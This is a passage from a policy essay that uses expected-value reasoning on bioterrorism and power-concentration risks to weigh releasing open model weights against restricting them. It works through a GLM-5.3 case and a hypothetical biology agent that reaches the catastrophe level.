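Either side can make this calculation useless by adding a large enough outcome. Suppose a release adds a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction, and extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives. The expected loss is 10 million lives, the same as the loss from restriction in the first example. An opponent of restriction can do the same by supposing that restriction adds a tiny chance of a permanent dictatorship. The result then depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

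Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger asks for somebody's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely the promise is, the stranger can always make the reward bigger.

If we ignore probabilities below some cut-off, the cut-off should apply to the general practice of releasing such models, not to each release separately. With a cut-off of one in 10,000 for each release, a thousand releases that each add one chance in 20,000 would all be allowed, and together they would add a chance of about 5%.

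Another response is to cap both harms at the same size. Bostrom considers a version of his hypothesis about extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's future, but chooses a lower threshold for his purposes. The examples here similarly count at most the people now alive. This cap may undercount what matters, and it will seem arbitrary to anyone who cares mainly about future generations. But it treats both sides equally and bases the decision on quantities that a trial or historical record can at least inform. If the decision depends only on a vast outcome with a tiny probability, a short delay is probably best, since it leaves both options open.

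The biological danger from a catastrophe-level model is too likely to dismiss as Pascal's mugging, as people sometimes do. In the table above, 1.4 attackers, each with an added 10% chance of success, give 0.14 expected successes in ten years, so at least one success is about as likely as rolling a six.

### Common errors and their signs

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Setting the worst case on one side against the average on the other | One harm has a frightening upper figure and the other has only a typical one |
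| Treating restriction as perfect | The closed model has a misuse risk of zero |
| Blaming one restriction for the effects of all of them | The figure for entrenched power is the same for one ability as for every strong model |
| Mixing periods | A yearly chance of attack appears beside a chance of tyranny over a century |
| Counting a defence twice | DNA screening lowers both the attacker's chance and the share that gets past defences |
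| Crediting openness with everything a model does | The benefits include work that people could do with a hosted version |
| Treating a threshold as a measure of added risk | The argument ends once somebody says that the model is "High" |

People on both sides compare the worst case of the harm they fear with an average case of the harm the other side fears. An opponent of release may compare an engineered plague that kills a billion people with slightly less competition between software companies. A supporter may compare permanent tyranny with the median bioterrorism incident, which killed nobody. Either can win the argument this way without saying anything false. A fair comparison gives both harms a low, a middle and a high estimate, and compares each estimate with its counterpart.

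Restrictions on closed models are never perfect in practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so this was far from an open release. But a comparison with open release should include such failures in the closed model's risk. If one attacker in five could get past a host's safeguards, withholding the weights would prevent only four-fifths of the deaths, and every break-even level would rise by a quarter.

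### A current case, GLM-5.3

Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which the company published in stages in August 2026, shows what the method can and can't do with a real model.

The number of attackers doesn't depend on the model, so the middle estimate of 14 in ten years still applies. Nobody has measured how much GLM-5.3 would help them, but there is indirect evidence. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out that their best closed models gave novices meaningful help, and open-weight models now trail closed ones by only months, so GLM-5.3 has probably reached the novice level.

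Z.AI's case for release is stronger when other public models are taken into account. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3 a few weeks earlier, and GLM-5.2 was already public. If those models had brought each attacker's chance to 1.9% and GLM-5.3 raised it to 2%, the release would add 0.1 percentage points, or 140,000 expected deaths over ten years. That is slightly fewer than the 200,000 deaths expected from withholding the dangerous biology, and far fewer than those expected from closing every strong model. Expected value therefore favours publishing, but the inputs are so rough that the comparison with withholding the biology is close to a tie.

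The other two rules go against the release. One limits the total increase in risk to 1 percentage point, measured from a fixed point before any of these models existed. Since then, each attacker's chance of success has risen from 1% to 2%, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds by about 12 percentage points. This exceeds the limit, even though most of the increase came from earlier models. The other rule requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough in biology, which it could not have done without testing GLM-5.3 after malicious retraining.

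Publishing GLM-5.3 looks narrowly defensible to me, mainly because Kimi K3 was already out. Z.AI staged the release, starting with vetted security partners, which dealt with hacking risks better than biological ones. The cheapest improvement for its next model would be to filter dangerous virology out of the training data and run a worst-case biology test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Both would cost little compared with the training run, and the filter would address the only part of the model where restriction comes close to being justified on the numbers.

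### A hypothetical model at the catastrophe level

Suppose a developer has built an AI agent that operates biological design tools much better than any existing system. In trials on harmless stand-ins, small teams of trained biologists make more progress with it in weeks than specialist laboratories used to make in years. Outside reviewers conclude that such a team could use it to start an outbreak worse than any in history.

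Few people could use this ability, and they would make perhaps 1.4 serious attempts in ten years. That estimate may be too low, because a group like Aum Shinrikyo might now find biology worth another try. Nothing already public offers the same help, so the whole 10-point increase counts as added risk. The developer could not rely on filtered training data to stop trained biologists, on vaccines to stop a fast-spreading new disease, or on a small attack to give warning.

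The release would then cause 70 million expected deaths. The break-even level is an added chance of about 0.3 percentage points if the alternative causes 2 million deaths, and 1.4 points if it causes 10 million, so 10 points is far above either. To favour publication, you would have to believe that withholding this one model raised the chance of an outcome as bad as a billion deaths by 7 percentage points. I can't think of a plausible way it would, particularly if several independent institutions had access and could watch each other.

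Under all three decision rules, the developer should not publish the weights. It shouldn't offer the model to the public as a hosted service either, because if one attacker in ten got past the safeguards, the expected death toll would still be 7 million. Anthropic's recommended standard for its novel threshold supports the same conclusion, since it requires that even well-resourced attackers be unlikely to get past safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Until a company can make that case, it should limit access to vetted laboratories and monitor them. There is some precedent for holding back a company's best model. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being.

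The developer should also publish the estimate and redo it, perhaps every six months, because the result can change. If vaccines, cleaner air and early detection stopped 98% of the deaths, the same release would cause 1.4 million deaths, and publishing the weights would again be worth considering.
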